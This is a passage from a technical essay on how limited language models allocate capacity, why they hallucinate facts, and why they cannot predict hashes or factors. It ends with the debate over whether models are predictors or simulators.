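Longer training did not make up for a small share. Gu and colleagues trained the same model for 16 times as long with a share of 20%, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. At a share of 45%, about 450 appearances had been enough for 58% accuracy, so the number of appearances cannot explain the difference. Accuracy depended on how often the biographies appeared relative to everything else.

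A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, behaved similarly, staying near zero at a share of 30% and reaching 80% at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had thresholds, but these are weaker evidence about capacity because they probably reflect short training more than lack of room. Those models trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, which would fill a tiny fraction of their capacity.

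Models can show the same effect when learning a procedure instead of facts. When Gu and colleagues mixed web text with worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points, small models learned the procedure only above a threshold.

### The knapsack explanation

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps with the allocation rule. All the biographies appear equally often, so a bit used to store any of them improves prediction by the same amount. The best model stores the most useful regularities in web text first, so each additional bit used on web text helps less as the model grows. The best model therefore stores no biographies until the next regularity in web text would help less per bit than a biography. All additional room then goes to biographies until the model has stored every one.

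They make this precise by defining capacity, M, as the number of bits of information that the model contains about the true distribution. Suppose that the lowest possible loss on web text is C + A/M^α. One more bit then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). Let r be the biographies' share of the training text and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing facts is worthwhile when

r p > (1 − r) αA / M^(α+1).

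When r is small, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A model can leave out a whole dataset even if it has enough capacity to store all of it, because using that capacity elsewhere improves its predictions more.

To test this prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies and found the lowest frequency at which models of each size still recalled them. They measured α at 0.283 for their web text, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283, and observed an exponent of 1.152. Doubling a model's size therefore reduced the threshold frequency by a factor of 2.2, rather than the predicted 2.4.

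They also tested published models on questions about Wikipedia subjects, using each article's page views to measure the subject's popularity. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity a subject needed before models answered reliably about it generally fell as a power law with model size. This agrees with the theory, but page views are a rough substitute for frequency in the training text, and larger models may also learn from fewer appearances.

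The Chinchilla formula provides a rough independent check. On the corrected fit, adding one parameter to a 70-million-parameter model lowers the loss by about 6.5 × 10^-9 bits per token. With 2 bits of storage per parameter and biographies making up 30% of the text, the threshold should be one appearance in about 440 million tokens. In the experiment, accuracy began to rise at about one in 110 million. The two figures come from different text and tokenizers, so a fourfold difference is reasonable.

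For Chinchilla, the same formula puts the threshold at about one appearance in 3 trillion tokens, more than twice the length of its training text. If that is even roughly right, Chinchilla had room for facts that appeared a handful of times, and it more likely failed to learn them because they appeared too seldom for training to store them in its parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats the number of skills a model learns as jointly limited by its parameters and the amount of unique data.

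The knapsack explanation also implies that a model can learn more facts from less data. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of them. They then discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the others more often, so that biographies kept the same share of the mixture. Accuracy over the full set rose to 39.8%. When they discarded only 37.5%, accuracy was near zero.

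Shortening the facts works for the same reason, as more of them fit into the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these entries totaled 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Sharp thresholds depend on the facts being equally common and equally hard to store. Real datasets mix well-known facts with obscure ones, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to become gradual across a whole dataset, while each fact still has its own threshold.

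### Contexts with many continuations need more room

Two equally common contexts can take very different amounts of a model's capacity to store. "The capital of France is" has one obvious continuation, whereas "She walked into the" has dozens. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a model needs about k times as much capacity to store a context with k equally likely continuations as to store a context with one.

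With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes 15.6 bits to specify a single token and about 134 bits to specify a set of ten, because there are about 2^134 such sets. But a model that has stored the set saves only 12.3 bits each time the context appears, since it still cannot tell which of the ten tokens will come next. Each bit used to store the set therefore saves only about an eleventh as much as a bit used for an equally common context with one continuation.

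Zucchet and colleagues derive the same relationship from the way a transformer produces its predictions. The layers turn each context into a list of h numbers, its embedding. The model then multiplies the embedding by a matrix to get a score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. Storing a context with k continuations changes the scores of k tokens, and because all contexts share the matrix, each change slightly disturbs the predictions for other contexts. With n contexts, the variance of this disturbance is about nk/(hd). The disturbance overwhelms the correct scores once n exceeds roughly hd/k, so the number of contexts that fit is proportional to 1/k. They also prove that no other matrix can do much better.

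The embedding must also be long enough. A model has to produce d scores from an embedding of h numbers, and h is usually much smaller than d. Some combinations of probabilities are therefore impossible, however good the rest of the model is. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities. Zucchet and colleagues prove that the length needed to represent any set of k equally likely tokens grows in proportion to k. If the layers can produce perfect embeddings, 2k numbers are enough. Real embeddings are imperfect, and allowing for that adds a factor of about log(d/k).

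Ambiguous contexts are slower to learn too. When a context has k equally likely continuations, each follows it only one time in k, so the training signal for each is weaker. In a simplified model of training, the forward divergence at first falls at a rate proportional to 1/k, and the divergence that remains late in training is roughly proportional to k. Random variation in which tokens appear in the training text also adds noise. With a constant step size, this noise leaves a permanent error proportional to (k − 1)/k, which is zero when k = 1.

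To test these predictions, Zucchet and colleagues generated text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text. Among equally common contexts, the model's predictions were worse for those with more continuations. It consistently erred by giving probability to words that never followed the context, the mass-covering behaviour that cross-entropy produces. More parameters or longer training improved predictions about equally for all contexts, but longer embeddings mainly helped those with more continuations.

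For real text, they compared the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the 13-billion-parameter version, which stood in for the true distribution. They estimated how common a context was by counting similar contexts in a large sample of text. Again, the smaller model's predictions differed more from the larger model's in ambiguous contexts than in equally common unambiguous ones. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, because the larger model also makes errors and may share some of them with the smaller one.

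In some rare contexts, however, the two models agreed closely because the next token was a copy of something earlier in the passage, and a model needs to store a general copying mechanism only once. Similarly, a model doesn't need to store the continuations of "She walked into the" and "He walked into the" separately. The factor of k applies to contexts that have nothing in common, so it probably overstates how much capacity ambiguity requires in natural language.

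### What training picks up first

The allocation rule describes where training would end if it found the best model. It does not describe the order in which models learn, but they similarly learn common and simple patterns first.

The simplest predictions use only how common each token is. Slightly better ones also use the previous token. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues generated artificial text from each of these rules and measured the loss of Pythia models on it throughout training. The loss reached its low point first on the text based on single-token frequencies, then on the text based on pairs, both between about 64 and 256 steps. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict real sentences. In larger models they later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up the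 statistics of an unfamiliar text while processing it.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended this to more than 1,400 saved versions of models, including some with two architectures other than the transformer. They compared each model's predictions with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words. During training, the predictions most closely resembled the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Larger models moved further from these simple frequencies. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to keep relying on the simple frequencies because they lack the capacity for more complex relations.

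*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the best-known theory of how this continues. It proposes that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the skills that remain after learning the first n contribute a loss proportional to 1/n^α. The total loss then follows a smooth power law, even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that have similar effects on a model's parameters and found tentative evidence that skills in real text follow such a distribution.

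Later work supports the general idea but not all the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that models learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than strictly one after another.

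Some skills also build on others, so frequency is not the only thing that matters. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on words and finding facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by a fixed level of accuracy rather than a fraction of the model's best score. Tasks that combined two operations usually came after both of their parts, so a very useful skill may come late because it depends on others.

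It is hard to tell whether models favour simple patterns or just frequent ones, because simple patterns tend to be frequent. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that the bias is towards frequency. Under the allocation rule, both should matter, because learning a frequent pattern reduces loss more often and storing a simple one takes less capacity.

### What a missing fact looks like

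Suppose a model has not stored a person's birthday and has to continue the sentence "She was born on". It can still predict that a date will follow and give each date a probability that matches how common it is among people. This distribution is worth storing because it takes up little room and helps with every person. If the model has no other information about the person, predicting this distribution also gives the lowest expected loss.

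A date drawn from this distribution looks normal but is right only about once in 365 tries. The model's loss on the day and month is about 8.5 bits, compared with near zero for a model that had stored the birthday. Over a billion tokens, that difference hardly affects the average loss, but a user who asks for this person's birthday will almost always get a false answer.

A model that lacks a specific fact can still use patterns narrower than the general distribution. It may have stored that people with a certain kind of name tend to come from Brazil, or that professional footballers are rarely over forty. Such patterns apply to many people, so they help with more predictions than individual facts do. They also make the model's false details more plausible. The broadest fallback is the overall frequency of each token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma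 and Pythia models all encode these frequencies along a single direction in their internal representations. In Pythia, this encoding appeared within a few thousand training steps.

Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

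Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from fitting the distribution of text, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare generating statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this second task after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They show that

share of errors in generated text ≥ about 2 × share of mistakes in telling true from false,

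minus two corrections. One is small when there are many more false answers than true ones, as with birthdays. The other measures miscalibration, here the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and in real text. Cross-entropy training keeps the second correction small, because a model with such a difference could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

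If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of arbitrary facts that appear once estimates how often the model will encounter facts that never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict real text badly.

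This estimate is less exact than it looks. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, an earlier version of the bound is uninformative once the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in practice and found that its coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data.

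The estimate from single appearances also does not cover facts that a model has seen often but not stored. In the longest run by Gu and colleagues, each biography appeared about 3,000 times, so the estimate would be zero, yet the model got almost every detail wrong. Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for such cases, which depends on how well the best model in the family could tell true statements from false ones. Their example resembles the model that could not remember "New" or "Los". A model that sees only the previous two words cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when "she" and "he" are equally common.

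A reader cannot tell from one answer whether a model has stored a fact, since a remembered date and a random one look the same. But a base model usually puts most of the probability on a birthday it has stored, and otherwise spreads it over hundreds of dates. Asking several times can therefore show that the fact is missing, as it did with the three dates from DeepSeek-V3.

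## What does a model predict for hashes and other tokens it cannot compute?

When a model cannot carry out the rule that determines the next token, it gets its lowest loss by treating the token as random. In a hexadecimal cryptographic hash, this means giving each of the sixteen possible characters the same probability. To predict the hash correctly, the model would need more computation, rather than the extra storage it would need to recall a birthday it hasn't memorized, and ordinary training gives it no way to learn the answer gradually.

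### Hashes, one-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Software projects publish hashes so that users can check their downloads. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in it flips about half of the 256 bits.

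A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment, but recovering them from their product can take years. Formally, a function f is one-way if every fast algorithm that sees f(x), for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that length.

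A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. A common method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites an equivalent definition, which is that no fast algorithm can use the string so far to guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss would. A fast model therefore can't predict the next token of such a string noticeably better than chance.

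Nobody has proved that one-way functions or pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers rely on the standard candidates because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

### When a model can predict a hash

When a web page gives the SHA-256 hash of a file that the model has never seen, no known feasible method can predict the hash better than by treating all sixteen possible characters as equally likely at each position. The best prediction is therefore uniform, with an expected loss of log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, or 256 bits (about 177 nats) over the 64-character hash. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss. If a model gave one character a probability of 50% and divided the rest evenly among the other fifteen, its expected loss would be 4.66 bits per character, or 42 extra bits over the hash. Better knowledge of grammar,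 law or chemistry doesn't help the model predict the characters. Such knowledge helps only with the surrounding format, such as when a hash is about to begin and that it ends after 64 characters.

How much of these 256 bits is excess loss depends on how many files could have been hashed. The prediction optimum has unlimited computation, so it could list every possible file, hash each one and add up the probabilities. For a long file that the context barely describes, there are far more than 2^256 possibilities, so the optimum's prediction is almost uniform too and almost none of the loss is excess. But if the page gives the hash of a random six-digit PIN, there are only a million possibilities. The optimum's loss is about 20 bits, and a model that predicts uniformly has an excess of about 236 bits.

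When the original text appears just before its hash, as in a programming tutorial, it fully determines the hash, so the optimum's loss is zero. An ordinary computer can calculate the hash in less than a millisecond. But SHA-256 runs through 64 rounds for each block of input, and each round uses the result of the one before. A transformer would probably need several layers per round, and it would have to finish every round before predicting the hash's first character. A model that cannot do this incurs the full 256 bits of loss, all of it above the optimum.

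A model can predict some hashes without computing them. If the same hash appeared earlier in the document, the model can copy it. When the next hash is equally likely to be any of sixteen earlier ones, the model's total loss is about 4 bits over the first character or so and almost zero over the rest. A hash that occurs on many pages can also be worth memorising, such as the hash of an empty file, which begins e3b0c442 and appears whenever programs hash empty input by mistake. Memorising such a hash takes 256 bits of capacity, and each stored bit reduces the loss by as much as a bit of any other arbitrary fact of the same frequency.

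| Hash | Loss of the prediction optimum | Loss of a realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| New hash of an unseen file | 256 bits, or fewer if the file is easy to guess | 256 bits |
| New hash just after its plaintext | 0 | 256 bits |
| Repeat of a hash earlier in the document | A few bits at most | A few bits |
| Hash common in the training data | Near 0 if the context identifies it | Near 0 if the model has stored it, otherwise 256 bits |

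When a model generates a new hash instead of copying or remembering one, it draws 64 random characters. The result looks like a real hash, but the chance that it is correct is 1 in 2^256.

### Entropy for an observer with limited computation

Ordinary entropy ignores the cost of computation, so it gives a hash zero entropy once the plaintext is known. Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that take this cost into account. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total of

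length of P in bits + E[log₂ (1/P(X))].

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's predictions. Its value for the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. The length of that program is the epiplexity, S_T, which measures how much structure the observer can extract from the data. A random string has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probabilities. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

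Finzi and colleagues then prove what happens with a pseudorandom generator G that turns a random k-bit seed into n bits. Write ε for the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling the output from random bits, and c for a small constant. Their Theorem 9 compares with the ordinary entropy as follows:

- ordinary entropy: H = k
- time-bounded entropy: n − 2 − nε < H_poly ≤ n + c
- epiplexity: S_poly ≤ c + nε

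When a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output, the output's ordinary entropy is 256 bits, but a fast observer needs almost a million bits to describe it. The observer also learns almost nothing from the output, since no fast program does much better than one that treats it as random.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test for randomness. A predictor's probabilities add up to one, so it can assign a probability of at least 2^−(n−t) to at most 2^(n−t) strings. A random string is among these with probability at most 2^−t. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, the predictor could be used to quickly tell the outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. Adding up the possible savings over all t gives about one bit, plus nε.

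Their Theorem 12 compares the output with the seed:

H_poly(output) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε − c.

A deterministic calculation can create almost n − k bits of apparent randomness for an observer who can't reverse it, even though it can never increase ordinary entropy.

Both theorems hold even if the observer has a lot of extra information, so they apply to a model however training found its parameters. But they describe what happens as seeds grow, and don't give a limit for a particular model on a particular generator. A language model also does far less computation per token than "polynomial time" allows. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller differences, such as between a fixed number of layers and a variable number of steps, probably matter too.

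### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The dataset for each rule contained 100 million tokens.

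| Rule | A cell's next state | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly to the best possible level | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these is true: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Made no progress | Maximal | None |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these is true: the cell is 1; either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

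Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so the optimum's loss is zero. Under rule 15, 48 steps shift the row by 48 cells, which a model learns easily. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly regular ways, and a model can learn more and more of these regularities. Rule 30 is almost the same length as rule 54, yet the models predicted its cells no better than chance. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn to predict its results.

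In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, transformers reached the lowest possible loss, so the difficulty comes from applying the rule many times in a single prediction rather than from the rule itself. But nobody has proved that 48 steps of rule 30 are hard to shortcut, and the measured entropy is only an upper limit, because a different or larger model might do better.

### Why partial progress earns nothing

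Long multiplication is also hard to do in one pass, but a model can learn it in parts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Learning either pattern lowers the model's loss straight away, and the model can build on what it has learned.

No part of a hash is easier to predict than the rest, since every character depends on the whole input in a complicated way. A model that correctly computed only the first 32 rounds of SHA-256 would predict the hash no better than one that computed none, because pieces of the final answer appear only in the last few rounds. Training makes small changes to the parameters that lower the loss on recent text, so it does not favour a change that gets only the early rounds right.

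A model can predict the hash of an unseen file better than chance only if it can compute the hash and sometimes guesses the file correctly. Suppose it could guess correctly one time in a million and hash its guess perfectly. Its best prediction would give that hash a probability of about one in a million and spread the rest evenly over the other possible hashes. Compared with a uniform prediction, this would save an average of only 0.0002 bits per hash. If its guesses were right one time in ten billion, it would save 0.00000002 bits.

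Even these tiny savings lower cross-entropy, so a predictor with unlimited computation would make them. In practice, random variation between batches of text would be much larger than the savings, and a model with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by using its parameters for other predictions. A steadily falling loss on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that a model is getting closer to breaking hashes.

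### Factoring prompts

A sentence in plain English can pose the same problem. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A computer can factor this eleven-digit number instantly by trying every divisor up to about 224,000, but no known method is fast enough for numbers with many hundreds of digits.

Cao and Vempala define a set of documents that each state a number m and its two prime factors, which are random primes of equal length. A program can write these documents easily by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token model must write m before the factors, so it has to factor m to continue correctly. Cao and Vempala assume that every polynomial-time algorithm factors m at most 1% of the time once the primes are long enough. Under this assumption, the statistical distance between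 the documents produced by a fast next-token model and the real ones is at least 0.99. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of documents, and its maximum is 1.

The best feasible prediction for a factor is nearly uniform, but a model can learn that a large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that the smaller factor can't exceed the square root of m. If the primes have 100 digits, these patterns reduce the loss by only a few bits, leaving more than 300 bits on the first factor. Once the model has the first factor, it can find the second by division, which is much easier than factoring. The excess loss therefore falls mainly on the first factor, even though m determines both.

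Cao and Vempala's main theorem is a positive result about how closely a trained model can match its data when only a limited observer compares them. The factoring example shows why they need to limit the observer, but it doesn't mean that next-token prediction fails in general.

### What unpredictable tokens cost the rest of the model

Most obviously, hashes that a model can't predict add a constant to its loss. If a hash appears once in every 10,000 tokens, the average loss rises by 177/10,000, or about 0.018 nats per token. That is roughly a ninth of Chinchilla's estimated excess loss. The constant cancels out when comparing two models on the same text if both predict the hashes uniformly.

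The loss on hashes affects estimates of the loss floor. Suppose that every one of these hashes comes right after its plaintext. The plaintext determines the hash, so the hash's true entropy is zero and the entire 0.018 nats is excess loss. This excess is the same for every model in a typical set of training runs, so a fitted scaling curve includes it in E, the constant meant to equal the loss of the prediction optimum. Finzi and colleagues estimate time-bounded entropy from such curves and likewise find that E remains however much computation they allow. E can therefore be higher than the entropy of the text, and the true excess loss is then larger than the estimate from the fit.

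Unpredictable tokens also add noise to training. Even when a model correctly gives each hexadecimal character a probability of 1/16, training pushes up the score of the character that occurs and pushes down the other fifteen. These pushes cancel on average, but the push from each character, measured on the scores, is roughly 70 to 100 times as large as the push from a token that the model correctly predicted with 99% probability. In the simplified model of training by Zucchet and colleagues, this noise leaves a lasting error but does not slow learning on average.

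Predicting hashes probably takes up little of a model's capacity in a single pass over the data. Unlike most ambiguous contexts, all hashes share the same sixteen possible continuations, so the model has to store only one distribution for them. Repeated passes could use more capacity, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising individual hashes, which doesn't help it predict new text. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, memorising a million 256-bit hashes would fill 64 to 128 million parameters.

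### Leaving such tokens out of training

Developers can avoid some of these problems by not training on tokens that a model can't learn. The simplest approach is to search for strings of 64 hexadecimal characters and exclude them from the loss. This misses most other unpredictable text, such as passwords and random identifiers.

Excluding every token with a high loss would also remove tokens that involve useful facts or skills the model hasn't learned yet. Rho-1, a training method from 2024, compares the model with a reference model trained on carefully chosen text, and trains on the tokens where the model's loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. Both models have a loss of about 4 bits per character on a new hash, so the difference is near zero and the method tends to skip it. But it can also skip a difficult token that neither model predicts yet, even if the model being trained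 could eventually learn it.

One could also choose data by its epiplexity, which measures learnable structure separately from noise. One can estimate it roughly from the area between a training curve and its final loss. A hash adds almost nothing to this area because its loss hardly falls. Finzi and colleagues found that data chosen by ADO, an existing selection method, had higher epiplexity than data from standard sampling. Models trained on the ADO data also did better on later tasks and on other collections of text. This supports choosing data by epiplexity but doesn't isolate the effect of removing uncomputable tokens, because ADO also changed the rest of the data.

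If a model never trains on hashes, nothing in its training pushes it to predict their characters uniformly. It might give one character far too much probability, which would raise its loss on hashes it later encountered. The uniform distribution is so simple that a few examples should be enough to prevent this.

### The boundary depends on the available computation

Whether a token looks random depends on the observer's computing resources. Finzi and colleagues showed this by training models to predict 32 cells after 4 steps of rule 30, with some of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, there were 2^h possible starting rows. The loss eventually fell to the true minimum of h bits, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The models seemed to try every possible starting row and rule out those that didn't match the cells seen so far.

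Writing out intermediate steps can also change what a model can compute. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the rows in between. The step-by-step model did worse with little computation. Above a threshold, it suddenly did better and its epiplexity dropped, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly instead of relying on many learned patterns.

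A chatbot that writes out its reasoning or runs a program can likewise compute the hash of a text it is given, or try all one million possible PINs. This doesn't reduce a base model's loss on the same hash in its training text, where the intermediate steps are missing. It also doesn't help with the hash of a long unseen file, which is unpredictable even at the prediction optimum.

Advances in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, can also make apparent randomness computable. In September 2026, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and published the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 processor-years. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896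 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2048-bit numbers used in practice. The record does not change a language model's best feasible prediction for the factors of a 270-digit number, because the model still has only a fraction of a second per token.

A better attack might reduce the computation enough to matter. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher that can serve as a pseudorandom generator, though the full version remains secure. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards can use SHA-256, which suggests that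 the weaknesses are not in SHA-256.

Even a broken hash function can remain unpredictable. Since 2004, researchers have been able to construct two files with the same hash under MD5, an older function. This makes MD5 unsafe for checking downloads, but it doesn't help anyone predict the MD5 hash of a file they haven't seen. A language model would predict such a hash better only if an attack revealed a pattern in the output and the model could compute that pattern within its layers.

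## Does a limited predictor reproduce the process that wrote the text?

A limited predictor reproduces the writer's process only when that is also the least compute-intensive way to predict the text. Otherwise it may learn something simpler, such as treating a hash as random characters, or something more complicated, such as a large collection of patterns in place of one short rule that would take too long to run.

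### Predictors, imitators and simulators

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, argued that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A list of products followed by their prime factors, like the factoring prompts described earlier, is easy to write but hard to predict. So is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, because the writer only has to compute each hash, while the predictor would have to reverse it.

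Yudkowsky's other examples were less artificial. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to know how the experiment would turn out. A writer can spend an hour on a few verses that the model must predict immediately. Someone making up nonsense words can choose any they like, but a perfect predictor would have to work out which ones that person was about to choose. Yudkowsky concluded that language models are predictors rather than imitators or simulators, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

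The word "simulator" comes from janus, a pseudonymous writer who compared language models to the laws of physics. The same laws govern people and rocks, and one model can similarly generate text by many characters without sharing their goals. janus wrote that a predictor becomes a simulator once a program repeatedly draws tokens from it. The two descriptions are compatible because "predictor" refers to the function that assigns probabilities, while "simulator" refers to what that function produces when it runs in a loop. Neither implies that the model goes through the same internal steps as the writer did, or rules it out.

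Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed that human ability is no ceiling for prediction, but objected to comparing the difficulty of tasks that nobody can do perfectly. Human brains also predict signals from the senses, and predicting those perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. What a system learns depends on its data, its design and how it uses limited resources. Kulveit expected a limited predictor to devote little capacity to nonsense words or random slips. The simplest way to predict systematic mistakes, however, is often to go through the reasoning that produces them.

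Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to do the task language models are trained on. Kulveit still found the comparison uninformative, because people could not match GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, at predicting web text, and GPT-4 could not do what people do with their senses. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that humans are predictors of sense data on the same level that language models are predictors of tokens.

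Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the games, and we can infer almost nothing about how that player chooses a move from the difficulty of perfect play.

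Christiano also suggested testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will turn out, either directly or by writing out how a person would think the question through. If the written-out reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take. He expected both direct prediction and copied reasoning to matter, since a model has information about news stories that no person has, and he treated the balance between them as an empirical question.

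### A hash followed by its text

A participant in the same debate adapted Yudkowsky's hash example to test the simulator view. Suppose a program writes every document in a collection by picking a text, computing its SHA-256 hash, and printing the hash followed by the text. A system that could compute hashes could generate flawless new documents in the same way, by choosing a text before it printed anything.

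Cross-entropy training leads to a different result. Suppose the texts have 500 bits of entropy, so even the prediction optimum can barely predict the hash. But given the hash, the optimum can rule out nearly all the texts. A limited predictor can't reverse the hash, so it has to predict the text as if the hash were not there.

| Predictor | Loss on the hash (bits) | Loss on the text (bits) | Total (bits) |
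|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction optimum | 256 | 244 | 500 |
| Limited predictor | 256 | 500 | 756 |

The limited predictor's excess loss is all on the text, even though the hash is the part that looks random. When it generates a document, it produces a random hash and then an unrelated text, with a 1 in 2^256 chance that the two match. This is the same kind of error as "New Angeles" in the example of paired city names. The model in that example made the error because it had no memory of the first word, whereas this predictor retains the whole hash but can't do the computation needed to use it.

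Settling on a text in advance would make the samples coherent but the predictions worse. Suppose the model picked a text, computed its hash and gave each character of the hash a probability of 90%. A real document almost always contains a different text, so the favoured character would be right only one time in sixteen. The expected loss would be 6.8 bits per character instead of 4, or 434 bits for the whole hash instead of 256. It would hardly help to start with many candidate texts and discard those that don't fit the characters so far, because any feasible number of candidates is a negligible share of the 2^500 possibilities.

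Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities the model gives to real tokens, so it doesn't check whether a generated hash matches the generated text. Some image generators are instead trained in a generative adversarial network, where a second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from real examples. If that second network could compute hashes, it would reject every mismatched document, and the generator would improve by choosing the text first. Yudkowsky therefore described prediction as the harder task. Christiano disagreed for cases where a generator must convincingly continue a given beginning. If the beginning is a real hash, the generator must find the matching text, which is no easier than predicting it.

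Another participant objected that a model gains something even from a tiny chance of guessing the text, and that it might learn to hash its guesses on easy texts and carry this over to hard ones. The objection is right about easy texts. If every text comes from a list of 1,000 common phrases, a model that treats hash and text as unrelated has a loss of about 266 bits per document, while a model that has stored all the pairs has a loss of only 10. Storing the hashes takes 256,000 bits, or roughly 100,000 parameters, so even a small model could store them and would then generate documents in which the hash matches the text.

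The reply was that one can always choose texts with more entropy, and that training in practice selects against a strategy that almost never succeeds. Such rare successes reduce the loss too little to justify the capacity they would require. SHA-256 is also an extreme example of a wider class of functions that a model can compute in one direction but not the other.

### The same information in a different order

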